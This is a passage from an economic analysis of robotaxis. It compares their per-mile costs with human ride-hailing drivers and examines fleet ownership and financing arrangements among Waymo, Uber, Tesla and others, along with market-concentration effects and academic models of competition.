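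### When a robotaxi becomes cheaper than a driver

Adding up these costs for an Ojai at $125,000 gives the following totals. They use the lower insurance estimate and treat the running costs as costs per mile driven, which makes each of them nearly twice as high per paid mile when half the driving is empty. (Rounding causes small differences in the sums.)

| Cost | Per mile driven | Per paid mile, 41.1% empty | Per paid mile, 47.9% empty |
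|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $0.48 | $0.81 | $0.91 |
| Insurance | $0.20 | $0.34 | $0.38 |
| Cleaning and depot | $0.15 | $0.25 | $0.29 |
| Remote assistance | $0.09 | $0.15 | $0.17 |
| Electricity | $0.05 | $0.08 | $0.10 |
| Total | $0.96 | $1.64 | $1.85 |

The Minnesota driver receives $12.87 for carrying a passenger 8 miles, or $1.61 a paid mile. About $0.73 of that pays for the driver's time. A robotaxi is cheaper when its more expensive car, additional empty miles and support staff together add less than $0.73 a paid mile. On these figures, the Ojai costs about the same as the driver in a good quarter and more in a bad one. The higher insurance estimate would raise its cost to between $1.89 and $2.14. The comparison slightly understates the cost of human-driven trips, because platforms pay for part of the liability insurance on those trips from their share of the fare. Neither cost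 includes running the app, taking payments or answering complaints.

A robotaxi can cost up to about $121,000 before it becomes more expensive than the Minnesota driver if 41.1 percent of its miles are empty, and up to $92,000 if 47.9 percent are. The higher insurance estimate lowers these limits to $81,000 and $53,000. A Jaguar exceeds all four limits, while a $30,000 car is below them all. An Ojai priced at the total cost of its parts, $58,000, would exceed only the lowest limit, which assumes both the higher insurance cost and the higher share of empty miles.

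Local pay matters just as much. If a driver in another city earned $28 an hour after the full cost of the car, about twice what the Minnesota driver earns, the $92,000 limit would rise to about $190,000. Robotaxis should therefore become cheaper than human drivers first in places where drivers earn well and rides are close together.

Published comparisons are often more favorable to robotaxis. The 虎嗅 article on the Cybercab puts Waymo's cost at $1.43 a mile and ride-hailing's at $1.71. The result depends heavily on whether an analyst divides costs by all miles or only by paid ones. For an Ojai, the total is $0.96 a mile over all miles and $1.85 over paid miles. The Boston Consulting Group's *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* projects that costs could fall as low as $0.80 a kilometer ($1.29 a mile) in the United States and the equivalent of $0.40 a kilometer in China. The firm expects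 adoption to be gradual.

The cars are cheap in China, but human driving is cheap there too. In the Shenwan Hongyuan estimates, which assume 20 orders and 160 paid kilometers a day per car, Baidu's fifth-generation car loses 335 yuan a day, the sixth loses 6 and the seventh makes 66. The assumed fare also rises with each generation, from 1.5 to 1.8 to 2 yuan a kilometer, which accounts for 80 of the 401 yuan of improvement between the fifth and seventh. At the sixth's fare, the seventh-generation car would make 34 yuan a day.

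According to AutocarMax, a human-driven electric car costs about 1.4 yuan a kilometer, and a driverless one without safety staff costs 1.13. At 100,000 kilometers a year, the driverless car would save about 27,000 yuan. The article puts the saving at about 60,000 yuan, but it assumes the lowest cost the driverless car might someday reach, 0.8 yuan a kilometer.

Pony.ai reported in *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025) that its newest cars covered their costs across Guangzhou, with 23 orders a day each. The company based this on a two-week average soon after launch. By February 2026, its cars in Shenzhen averaged 25 orders and 338 yuan of net revenue a day, compared with 257 yuan for a human ride-hailing driver there.

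Riders don't necessarily pay less. *Robotaxi business economics 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor SoftwareSeni, lists average ride prices in early 2026 of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber, $15.47 for Lyft and $8.17 for Tesla. Tesla's service had employees in the cars and an average wait of over 15 minutes. The figures cover a limited area and set of trips, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that Waymo was competing on something other than price.

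### Paying for the driving system

These totals exclude the cost of developing the driving software. Pony.ai spent $60.1 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, when it had 2,768 robotaxis. At that rate, it would spend about $87,000 a car per year, more than twice the price of the car. If every car had taken 23 orders a day, the spending would have been about $10 an order, while a Shenzhen order brought in about $2. Some of the money went to Pony.ai's trucks, so the figure for robotaxis is lower, though hardly as low as $2.

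Pony.ai can break even on each car in Guangzhou and still lose money as a company. Its per-car measure leaves out central research, the cost of starting up in new cities and expansion abroad, as 虎嗅's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) points out. The company's operating loss for the quarter was $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million.

Waymo's accounts are harder to read because Alphabet reports it together with several smaller businesses as Other Bets. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Other Bets had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on $372 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Divided among Waymo's 4,000 cars, the loss would be over $500,000 per car for the quarter. Waymo's own loss is probably smaller, since the other businesses have costs too. Much of the spending also goes toward opening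 new cities.

Development costs, unlike the other costs, barely depend on the number of cars. Pony.ai's research budget would come to $2,400 a year per car if it were spread over a fleet of 100,000. A rival developing its own system would have to spend a similar total before it carried its first passenger, while a ride-hailing driver needs a car and perhaps a loan to start working.

### How much capital one robotaxi replaces

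Suppose that a $100,000 robotaxi does the work of three drivers, each with a $25,000 car used half for work. Counting half of each car's value as business capital, the drivers' three households own $37,500 in total. The robotaxi requires about 2.7 times as much capital for the same work, and one company owns all of it.

The table shows how many dollars of robotaxi replace each dollar of drivers' business capital. This ratio depends on the robotaxi's price and how many drivers it replaces.

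| Drivers replaced | Their business capital | $30,000 robotaxi | $100,000 robotaxi | $125,000 robotaxi | $200,000 robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,500 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | $37,500 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | $62,500 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | $125,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

One Waymo car can plausibly replace three drivers only if they work part-time. The car provides about 133 rides a week. At 25 minutes a trip, a driver who works 40 hours a week provides 96, so the car replaces about 1.4 full-time drivers, or 5.6 who work ten hours each. But Waymo's rides in California are about half as long as the Minnesota trips, so in passenger miles the car replaces three quarters of a full-time driver, or three who work ten hours each.

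The assumption that half of each car's use is for work fits a full-time driver, but HR&A Advisors estimates that the share is only about 20 percent for a part-timer. The three part-timers therefore have about $5,000 each invested in the business, or $15,000 in all. Depending on the method of counting, one robotaxi replaces between $10,000 and $28,000 of drivers' business capital, less than the $37,500 in the example. Even a $30,000 robotaxi would slightly increase the capital the trade needs. Each robotaxi would replace more capital if it gave many more rides, which is possible because Waymo's cars do so much of their driving empty.

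Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The additional 16,000 would cost $2 billion at $125,000 each, or $3.2 billion at $200,000 each.

### Why a fleet for Saturday night stands idle on Tuesday

Utilization is the share of a car's available time or miles spent on paid work. It falls when the car drives around empty or sits parked. Driving empty uses electricity, dirties the car and sometimes requires remote help. Parking avoids those costs, but the owner still pays the capital charge, which is spread over fewer miles per year.

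Demand for rides varies through the week, so a company that wants to serve everyone on Saturday night has to own cars it doesn't need on Tuesday morning. If a city needs 400 cars most of the time and 1,000 for ten hours a week, a company that serves the peak with Ojais has to buy 600 extra cars, at a capital charge of about $20 million a year. That is about $63 per car for each hour the extra cars are needed, before running costs. The Minnesota driver supplies a car and the driving for about $31 an hour.

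The driver can charge so little because the household has the car anyway. Uber's case for combining robotaxis with human drivers is based on this difference. Uber told investors in early 2026 that robotaxis would provide a steady supply throughout the day, and human drivers would come out for rush hours, weekends and big events. Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* reports that Uber also wants robotaxis to deliver meals when few people need rides. Uber argues that Waymo's and Tesla's own networks lack this flexibility.

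In Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo's cars take rides through the Uber app alongside human drivers, Uber reported 30 percent more trips per vehicle per day and 25 percent shorter waits than on platforms that offer only robotaxis. If the additional trips meant 30 percent more paid miles, the Ojai's vehicle cost would fall from $0.91 to $0.70 a paid mile, enough to make the Ojai roughly as cheap as the Minnesota driver.

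But Uber has a stake in the result, which comes from comparing different cities. A small number of robotaxis with access to all of Uber's riders would be busy under almost any arrangement, and their advantage should shrink as more robotaxis share those riders. By Uber's count, driverless trips were only 0.1 percent of all ride-hailing trips in the world, so the company has not yet tested the idea at scale.

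The argument also weakens as cars get cheaper. An Ojai doing the same trips as a Minnesota driver costs about $13 an hour to run, which leaves $18 of the driver's $31 an hour to cover the capital charge. It has to run about 35 hours a week to be cheaper than the driver. A Jaguar would need 56 hours, but a $30,000 robotaxi needs only eight and a half, so a company could afford to buy one and run it for little more than the weekend rush.

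## Who buys and owns the robotaxis?

A company that buys a robotaxi does not necessarily control it. A ride-hailing driver who owns a car holds the registration, decides when and where the car works, and keeps its resale value, while Uber picks the passenger and sets the fare. Robotaxi contracts can divide these rights among several companies: legal title (the name on the registration), control of the software (including where the car may drive and whether it runs at all), control of dispatch and price (the choice of passenger and fare), and the residual claim (any remaining income and resale value).

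| Arrangement | Legal title | Driving software | Dispatch and price | Residual claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's own car on Uber | Driver, often with a lender's lien | None | Uber, though the driver can refuse a trip | Driver, after the loan |
| Waymo's own app | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo's shareholders, after its lenders |
| Waymo cars on Uber (Austin, Atlanta) | Waymo | Waymo | Uber | Waymo's shareholders, after its lenders |
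| Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla's shareholders |
| Zoox (Las Vegas) | Zoox | Zoox | Uber or Zoox, depending on the app | Zoox's shareholders, mainly Amazon |
| Lucid cars with Nuro software (planned) | Uber or a fleet partner | Nuro | Uber | Whoever holds title, after any lenders |
| Fleet owned by an investment fund (proposed) | The fund | A developer | Uber | The fund, after any lenders |

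The last column is based on who pays for the car. A contract could share the money differently, and the companies keep most of those terms private.

### Waymo and Tesla keep everything

Waymo is the largest integrated operator, meaning a firm that develops the driving system, owns the vehicles and sells the rides. It reportedly plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the company also wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo added about 1,000 cars between February and October, or roughly 30 a week. Reaching 8,000 would take nearly 400 a week for the last ten weeks of the year, which looks unlikely unless a large batch was already waiting. The 2027 target needs about 260 a week. Hyundai plans to build tens of thousands of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, which makes that target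 more plausible.

Waymo also has $5 billion of new debt, enough to buy the 16,000 additional cars at the prices given earlier, with money left for depots and operating losses. If Waymo borrows the full amount at a little over 9 percent, it will owe about $460 million a year in interest, which is $115,000 for each of its 4,000 cars but only $23,000 a car on a fleet of 20,000. Waymo owes the interest even when its cars are parked, and it must pay lenders before Alphabet and the other shareholders. The rate is far higher than Alphabet would pay on its own debt, which suggests that the lenders are relying on Waymo's business rather than on a guarantee from Alphabet.

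Tesla also runs its own fleet, and it makes the cars. Keeping a Cybercab costs Tesla the manufacturing cost plus the profit it would have made by selling it. When Tesla and Waymo offer rides through their own apps, they don't have to bargain with another company over which trips a car takes or who pays for a worn tire. An integrated operator thus avoids the bargaining loss that Baker and Hubbard found with owner-operators, but it bears the whole loss if the cars turn out to be a bad investment.

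### Uber goes back to paying for vehicles

Uber tried to become an integrated operator itself. According to S&P Global Mobility, it set up a self-driving unit in 2015 and raised $1 billion for it in 2019 from SoftBank, Toyota and the parts maker Denso. After heavy losses and a fatal accident, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving startup, in December 2020. It also invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with a 26 percent stake. For the next few years Uber connected riders to other companies' robotaxis, much as it had connected them to drivers' cars, and its partners paid for the vehicles.

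Uber can rely on cars its partners own only for as long as those partners want to stay on its platform. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 300 Waymo cars in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta, all offered through Uber. Together they made up about 13 percent of Waymo's fleet of at least 3,800. Waymo then opened in Dallas and Orlando without Uber. *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'* (Yildirim, 2026) cites recent reports that point to the partnership ending in January 2028. A human driver who quits Uber takes away one car, but Waymo could take away more than 500 on the same day because it owns both the cars and the software. Khosrowshahi told investors that Uber wanted to avoid depending on one partner.

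On Uber's third-quarter 2025 call, its finance chief at the time said the company would "lean in with our balance sheet early on" to prove that fleets could be profitable, as Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)* reports. In August 2026, Khosrowshahi said in Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that the company expected to commit over $10 billion in the coming years to equity stakes, infrastructure and vehicle offtake, meaning promises to buy cars not yet built.

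Uber comes closest to owning a fleet through its commitments to buy vehicles. According to S&P Global Mobility, Uber invested $300 million in Lucid, an American maker of electric cars, in a deal for at least 20,000 Gravity SUVs that use software from the developer Nuro. A deal with Rivian, another electric-car maker, covers 10,000 R2 SUVs for a further $300 million. It could grow to 40,000 vehicles and $1.25 billion by 2031 if Rivian's self-driving technology meets agreed targets. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi said the Lucid could cost $70,000 to $80,000. At that price, 20,000 would cost $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion, about five times Uber's investment in Lucid's shares.

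Lucid is also a risk. An analyst on the same call asked whether it could deliver under a new chief executive who was cutting costs. Khosrowshahi replied that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs Lucid. The fund is also a large shareholder in Uber, so it has money in both the buyer and the seller.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, has a looser arrangement with Uber. Uber holds a stake in the company, but Zoox builds its own driving system and vehicle. In November 2026 it began accepting passengers through Uber in Las Vegas, with Los Angeles to follow in 2027. Singh (2026), in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, notes that Zoox keeps its own app, and that a rider who orders one of several regular Uber categories may now get a Zoox at no extra charge. Uber controls booking, dispatch and payment on those rides. Zoox can still fill its cars through its own app,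 which gives it a better outside option than a company without one.

Uber said that partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network, but TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) credits Uber with all of them. Buying that many cars at Lucid's price would cost $8.4 billion to $9.6 billion, nearly all of the $10 billion budget, which also has to pay for shares and depots. Either other investors will buy most of the cars or the cars will be much cheaper. The timing is also uncertain. S&P Global Mobility gives Uber's goal as 100,000 vehicles by 2027, while according to a headline in ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), on the November results, the company announced just over 2,000.

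### What Uber's accounts show so far

Uber reported $5.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, plus other investments that it valued at $12.5 billion, mostly shares in listed companies. It gave no figure for robotaxis it owned. Much of the $12.5 billion is unrelated to driverless cars. It probably includes a good part of the roughly $4 billion Uber had just spent on a stake in Delivery Hero, a German food-delivery group.

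The clearest effect on Uber's accounts has come from its shareholdings rather than from cars. Changes in the value of its stakes added $1.6 billion to pre-tax profit in the second quarter. In the third quarter they reduced it by $476 million, when net income was $512 million, according to secwatch.observer. Balaji Krishnamurthy, Uber's chief financial officer, has told investors to expect an effect on profits as the company gets closer to deploying cars at scale.

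Uber's stakes in its partners are partly a hedge. If Nuro or Zoox can someday demand most of the fare, Uber will get some of it back as a shareholder. The stakes also attract other money. Krishnamurthy said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 elsewhere. Still, Uber now puts up some of the money itself, whereas under the older model drivers brought the cars and Uber raised none of it.

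### The companies that look after the cars

Besides driving, drivers buy the car, charge and repair it, insure it and decide where to position it, Khosrowshahi said in an interview for Semafor's *Uber’s $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world* (2026). Uber now sells much of that work as a service to robotaxi companies through Uber Autonomous Solutions, a business it announced in its *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026). Belcourt, a stock-tracking site, lists the bank Santander, for financing, and the rental company Hertz alongside Uber Autonomous Solutions.

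Hertz could own robotaxis or service them for a fee. As an owner, it would buy cars in bulk and sell them used, as rental companies already do, and take the gain or loss on resale. As a servicer, it would clean and charge cars that belong to someone else. Moove took the second role in 2024, when it agreed to run Waymo's depots in Phoenix while Waymo kept ownership of the cars. Moove began by financing cars for ride-hailing drivers in Africa, who might own them once they had paid for them, but in Phoenix it serves a company that already owns thousands.

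### Who loses if a car stands idle or goes out of date

Fleet finance is mostly a way of deciding who takes which loss. Suppose a robotaxi costs $75,000, the middle of Khosrowshahi's range for the Lucid, and that after two years better technology makes it obsolete, so that it sells for $15,000. (The resale price and the loan and lease terms here are invented.)

If a fleet company bought the car with equity, meaning its shareholders' money, the shareholders lose $60,000 minus whatever the car has earned. They also bear the cost of every idle day.

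When a loan is secured on the vehicle, the lender may share the loss. If it lends 70 percent of the price, $52,500, over five years at 10 percent, the fleet company pays about $13,800 a year and still owes $34,400 after two years. Selling the vehicle repays $15,000 of the loan. The fleet company loses its $22,500 down payment, and if it has no other assets, the lender loses the remaining $19,400. A lender worried about this will ask for a bigger down payment or a guarantee from a company like Uber.

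Under a lease, an investor owns the car and rents it out. An investor who wants a 10 percent annual return and expects to sell the car for $30,000 after three years would charge about $21,100 a year. The company renting the car owes this even when the car is parked, so it bears the cost of idle time. The investor bears the loss if the car becomes outdated. If it sells for only half the expected price, for example, the shortfall is $15,000. If the rent is a share of fares, the investor also bears part of the risk of idle time.

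A guaranteed purchase shifts risk from the carmaker to the buyer before any cars are built. Lucid can plan a production line around 20,000 sales, and if demand for rides grows slowly, Uber has to find a use or a buyer for the cars.

The design of the car also matters to a lender. When a bank repossesses a ride-hailing driver's sedan, it can sell the car to anyone. A Gravity is an ordinary SUV with extra equipment, so it should keep some value without Nuro's software. A Cybercab or a Zoox has no steering wheel, so it can't be driven without the developer's software. The risk of idle cars is also harder to spread across a robotaxi fleet than across individual drivers, whose cars break down one at a time. TechSpot reported in 2026 that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis, nearly its whole fleet, because cars had driven into freeway construction zones. The fleet kept working on other roads,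 but a more serious fault in shared software could stop every car at once while loan payments were still due.

### Are robotaxis like hotels?

Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi, who previously ran the travel site Expedia, expects robotaxi ownership to look like hotel ownership. At an *All-In* podcast summit, he pointed out that Hilton and Marriott don't typically own their hotels. Briefly's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi said the real estate industry might hold the secret…* explains that the owners are often real estate investment trusts, companies that hold property for investors. The trusts typically pay for maintenance and taxes and receive rent. Khosrowshahi described to Semafor fleets owned by investment firms ("the Blackstones of the world") in big markets and by entrepreneurs with one or two garages in the suburbs.

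The comparison holds up well in one respect, since the company customers know doesn't have to own the building. Investors who want steady income can supply the money more cheaply than a technology company whose shareholders want growth. Uber has begun looking for such investors, and Krishnamurthy said it was working with "third-party financial sponsors" so that the fleet would not depend on Uber's balance sheet alone.

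It is less clear which hotel company Uber resembles. Hilton and Marriott set the standards for their rooms, but the developer of the driving system sets most of the standards for a robotaxi. Expedia only sends guests to hotels. Uber looks much more like Expedia on the Zoox rides in Las Vegas, where Zoox is like both the hotel brand and the hotel owner. The comparison to a hotel brand fits better for the Lucid cars, because Uber has some role in the vehicle.

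The comparison also says little about how the parties would divide the money. Khosrowshahi told Semafor that Uber generally keeps about 20 percent of what customers pay and that he was comfortable with that. Suppose a $75,000 car gives 25 rides a day, which is within the range Uber reports for robotaxis on its network, at an invented average fare of $15:

| Per car, per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fares | $136,900 |
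| Uber's 20 percent | $27,400 |
| Insurance, cleaning, remote help and electricity | $34,000 |
| Capital charge on the car | $19,800 |
| Left for the software developer and the owner | $55,800 |

The result is only a rough guide because it uses the running costs of a Waymo Ojai at Waymo's mileage. The car's owner already earns a 10 percent return through the capital charge, and it is unclear who gets the $55,800. That amount would fall to zero at about 12 rides a day if the car still drove as many miles. On a slow day, the owner bears the whole loss if the developer charges a fixed fee per mile, but splits it with the developer if the developer takes a share of fares.

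### Real power or a financial claim

An outside owner of a robotaxi would probably hold title and a claim on whatever income is left after other parties are paid, while the developer would decide whether the car runs and Uber would decide what it earns. A hotel owner who falls out with Marriott can sign with Hilton after paying for new signs and a renovation, and the building lasts for decades on land that keeps its value. The owner of a robotaxi that runs only on Nuro's software can't switch to another developer, and the car may last five years. Hart and Moore's argument against giving control to replaceable parties also applies, because one fund's money can easily replace another's.

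A large investor would still have some leverage, more than a driver has. Lenders and funds write conditions into their contracts, such as a minimum cash reserve or the right to replace the depot operator if payments are late. They could also ask the developer to keep supporting the software for a fixed number of years, which would protect them against the switch-off described earlier. The short life of the cars also helps them, because Uber and the developers would need new money every year. A fleet of 100,000 cars that last five years needs 20,000 new ones a year, or $1.5 billion at $75,000 each. Large investors could threaten to withhold that money, but an owner with one garage in the suburbs has too little to make such a threat.

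Car owners could gain bargaining power if the same car could run on more than one company's software. Khosrowshahi expects many developers to compete, as they do in AI models, and cited Nvidia's release of Alpamayo, a driving model that other companies can adapt. An owner who could replace Nuro with a rival would be much closer to the position of a hotel owner who can choose among brands. Uber would gain too, since developers competing for the same cars would have to accept a smaller share of the fare.

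The depot may resemble a hotel more than the car does. A lot near a city center with enough electric power is hard to replace, outlasts several generations of robotaxis, and can charge any developer's cars. Its owner can raise the rent when the lease ends. Uber has set aside more than $100 million for charging hubs, about a third of what it put into Lucid.

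## Does fleet ownership leave fewer competitors?

Uber and Lyft shared 98 percent of the American ride-hailing market in 2018, according to an early draft of Siddiq and Taylor's *Ride-hailing Platforms*, so a robotaxi company with its own app initially increases competition. Later competition depends on whether other companies can also afford a fleet and whether Uber and Lyft both stay in business after it enters.

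### Counting sellers and counting car owners

The concentration index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. It runs from near zero, when many tiny firms share a market, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose Uber sells 75 percent of the rides in a city and Lyft 25 percent. The index is 75² + 25² = 6,250. A robotaxi company then enters with its own cars and its own app and takes a quarter of all rides, from Uber and Lyft in proportion to their market shares. Uber drops to 56.25 percent and Lyft to 18.75 percent, and the index falls to about 4,141.

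Concentration measured by car ownership moves the other way. If 10,000 drivers each supplied 0.01 percent of the rides beforehand, the ownership index was 1. Afterward it is about 626, with 25² = 625 from the robotaxi company's 25 percent share and about half a point from all the drivers together.

For an entrant that takes a share *e* of all rides, written as a fraction, the arithmetic is:

**New sales index = old index × (1 − *e*)² + 10,000 × *e*²**

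The last term is also, near enough, the index for car ownership.

| Entrant's share of rides | Index for sales | Index for car ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,250 | about 1 |
| 10% | 5,163 | about 100 |
| 25% | 4,141 | about 625 |
| 40% | 3,850 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 4,063 | 2,500 |
| 75% | 6,016 | 5,625 |
| 90% | 8,163 | 8,100 |

As the entrant grows, sales become less concentrated until it has about 38 percent of the rides. Sales then become more concentrated, and the concentration index returns to its starting level when the entrant has about 77 percent. Ownership becomes more concentrated throughout.

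The result depends on whose riders the entrant takes. If they all come from Lyft, Lyft disappears, the city has two sellers with shares of 75 and 25 percent, and the sales index is 6,250 again.

Which app sells the ride also matters. Suppose the robotaxi company's cars supply a quarter of all rides but riders can book them only through Uber, as with Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. If Uber's share stays at 75 percent, the sales index is still 6,250, while the ownership index is 625. If the company then moves those rides to its own app, Uber has 50 percent, the other two apps have 25 percent each, and the sales index drops to 3,750 even though no car has changed owner.

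The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and every sales-based figure in the table is more than twice that. Dispersed car ownership did not protect riders by itself, because Uber set the fares for the privately owned cars. It mattered mainly because owners could switch to another app.

### Why fleets could end up with few owners

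A company with more cars in an area can usually reach a rider sooner, which is the core of density economies. If *N* free cars stand at random points in an area *A*, the average distance from a rider to the nearest one is about ½ × √(*A* ÷ *N*). With 100 free cars in 100 square miles, that is half a mile. If two companies instead have 50 free cars each, a rider who opens only one app is about 0.7 miles from the nearest car on that app. A company with more cars also drives fewer empty miles to each pickup, so its rides cost less to provide.

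Waiting times in the San Francisco Bay Area fit this pattern. Obi, which compares prices across ride apps, simulated 94,348 ride requests there between November 27, 2025 and January 1, 2026. According to Particle.news' *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap*, the average wait was 3.2 minutes for Uber, 5.1 for Lyft, 5.7 for Waymo and 15.3 for Tesla, whose fleet grew from just over 100 cars to about 170 during the study. By the square-root rule, Uber would have had about 3.3 times as many free cars near riders as Waymo, and Waymo seven times as many as Tesla. These ratios are rough because traffic and the number of riders on each app also affect waits.

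The advantage shrinks as fleets grow. At 20 miles an hour, going from 100 to 200 free cars in those 100 square miles shortens the drive to the pickup by about 26 seconds, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 shortens it by about 8 seconds. Density therefore puts a small fleet at a serious disadvantage, but a big city could have room for several large fleets, though a small town might not have room for two.

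Sunk costs, which a firm can't recover if it leaves the market, are a harder barrier to overcome. A robotaxi company that quits can sell its cars for something, but it gets little back for years of testing, mapping and software. Sunk costs also make an established company harder to compete with, because it can keep operating at fares below its total cost. For a Waymo Ojai with 47.9 percent empty miles, running costs are about $0.94 of the $1.85 total per paid mile. Once Waymo owns the car, it does better running it than parking it at any fare above $0.94, so a newcomer has to plan for fares that low before it buys its first car.

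General Motors is the clearest case of a company that paid these costs and left. It bought the developer Cruise for $1 billion, and Cruise was valued at $30 billion in 2021, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. In Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), Tunay Tunca, who studies operations management at the University of Maryland, points to research and fleet spending that GM could not recover, along with technical and regulatory trouble. GM had factories and a large balance sheet, so money was evidently not enough. Its exit left Waymo as the only company selling driverless rides in San Francisco at the time.

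Ride-hailing with human drivers has no such barrier, because many drivers work for two or more competing platforms at once. In Minnesota, about a quarter did. A new app can offer those drivers a better deal and have cars on the road within days. A robotaxi's owner and developer decide which companies can use it. A rival starting with 500 Ojais of its own would need $62.5 million at Morgan Stanley's price.

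Drivers remain available after the first fleet arrives, however, and hiring them may even become cheaper. In Siddiq and Taylor's draft, a platform can gain from its rival's robotaxis because the rival needs fewer drivers and bids less for them, which lets the platform pay its own drivers less. But the rival also has reason to cut its fares, so the platform's overall gain or loss depends on how readily drivers switch for better pay compared with how readily riders switch for lower fares. Companies can still enter the market by hiring drivers unless most drivers leave the trade.

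### What still lets rivals in

New developers keep entering the market. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Waabi, a self-driving software company, had raised up to $1 billion and planned to put 25,000 robotaxis on Uber. The deal spares Waabi the cost of finding riders, which is a large part of a new taxi service's expenses. It also makes Uber more important, since each developer that launches on Uber gives riders another reason to open its app.

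*Booking.com of robotaxi*, by the private research firm Sacra, describes an industry with four kinds of firm: integrated operators like Waymo, developers that license driving software to carmakers, apps that book the rides, and companies such as Moove that finance and maintain the cars. A firm can enter one of these businesses without paying for the others. High margins should also attract rivals. Sacra estimates that an operator like Waymo keeps about 60 percent of the fare after the direct costs of a ride, before the cost of financing cars at $50,000 to $175,000 each.

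Licensing could hide a different kind of concentration, though. If ten fleets licensed their software from one developer, they would count as ten owners and the ownership index could be low, but the developer could still raise its fee for all ten or stop their cars.

A fleet can also multi-home, or offer rides through more than one app, if its contracts allow it, as Zoox does in Las Vegas. In Austin and Atlanta, by contrast, Waymo's cars will stay on Uber alone until January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). Switching apps takes years and a new contract for these cars, while a human driver can do it between trips. Uber plans to keep listing Waymo's cars after January 2028 while the companies' agreement remains in effect.

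Cheaper cars reduce the cost of entry. At $30,000 a car, 500 robotaxis would cost $15 million instead of $62.5 million. But cheaper cars don't reduce the cost of developing a driving system, which for Pony.ai is higher than the cost of the cars. They therefore help existing developers, and fleet companies that license their software, more than firms that want to build their own systems.

### Three models of robotaxis and drivers

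Economists have tried to work out how competition between fleets and drivers ends, and they have reached quite different conclusions.

Auyon Siddiq of UCLA and Terry Taylor of Berkeley study two platforms that compete for both riders and drivers. In their draft, the game has two rounds. First, a platform chooses how many robotaxis to acquire, and its rival sees the number. Then each platform sets a fare and a wage, and its rides and drivers follow from two simple equations:

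**rides = *a* − *b* × own fare + *c* × rival's fare**

**drivers = *m* × own wage − *n* × rival's wage**

The robotaxis serve as many riders as they can, and drivers serve the rest. A platform's profit is what riders pay, minus wages and the cost of the fleet. The draft leaves out waiting times, so a bigger fleet doesn't make pickups faster in its model.

The final version of *Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Siddiq and Taylor, 2022) compares platform-owned robotaxis with individually owned ones. When the platforms own the cars, access to robotaxis lowers their profit if and only if the cars are expensive. When individuals own them, it lowers the platforms' profit only if the cars are cheap. Under both kinds of ownership, riders and drivers as a group lose only when the cars are expensive. Society as a whole, including the platforms, always gains from individually owned robotaxis but loses from platform-owned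 ones if they cost too much.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* explains the reversal more simply. A platform that has bought a fleet cuts its fares to fill it, and its rival responds. If the cars were expensive, both can lose more in fares than they save on drivers. Platforms that call in other people's cars avoid this commitment, but if those cars are cheap, either platform can call in plenty of them and start a price war. Siddiq considers a partnership between a ride-hailing company and a developer to be closer to owning a fleet, because the partners settle the number of cars in advance. If robotaxis lower both platforms' profits, the market may not support both for long. The model can't show this, because it always has exactly two platforms.

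Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, model a market with density economies, where a fixed fleet of robotaxis and a flexible pool of human drivers serve uncertain demand. They vary whether one system dispatches both kinds of car and whether one company or several competing ones supply the robotaxis, and they compare the results with a market that has only human drivers.

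| | One robotaxi supplier | Several competing suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dispatch | Prices fall (closest to Atlanta, where Waymo's cars are on Uber) | Prices fall further (closest to Uber's plans) |
| Separate dispatch | Prices can end up higher (closest to San Francisco) | Prices may rise or fall, but stay below those of a single supplier |

The worst case for riders is separate dispatch, a single robotaxi supplier and drivers who respond strongly to changes in pay. A likely reason is that robotaxis draw riders away from the drivers' network, many drivers leave, and those who remain are farther from each rider. Human-driven rides then become slower and more expensive to provide, so the robotaxi company faces less competition to hold its fares down. In this case, cheaper cars raise the company's profit but may not help riders.

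When a robotaxi company moves its cars from Uber's app to its own, the concentration index based on sales falls, which usually suggests more competition. But in Lian and van Ryzin's model, lower prices are guaranteed only when the cars stay in a shared system.

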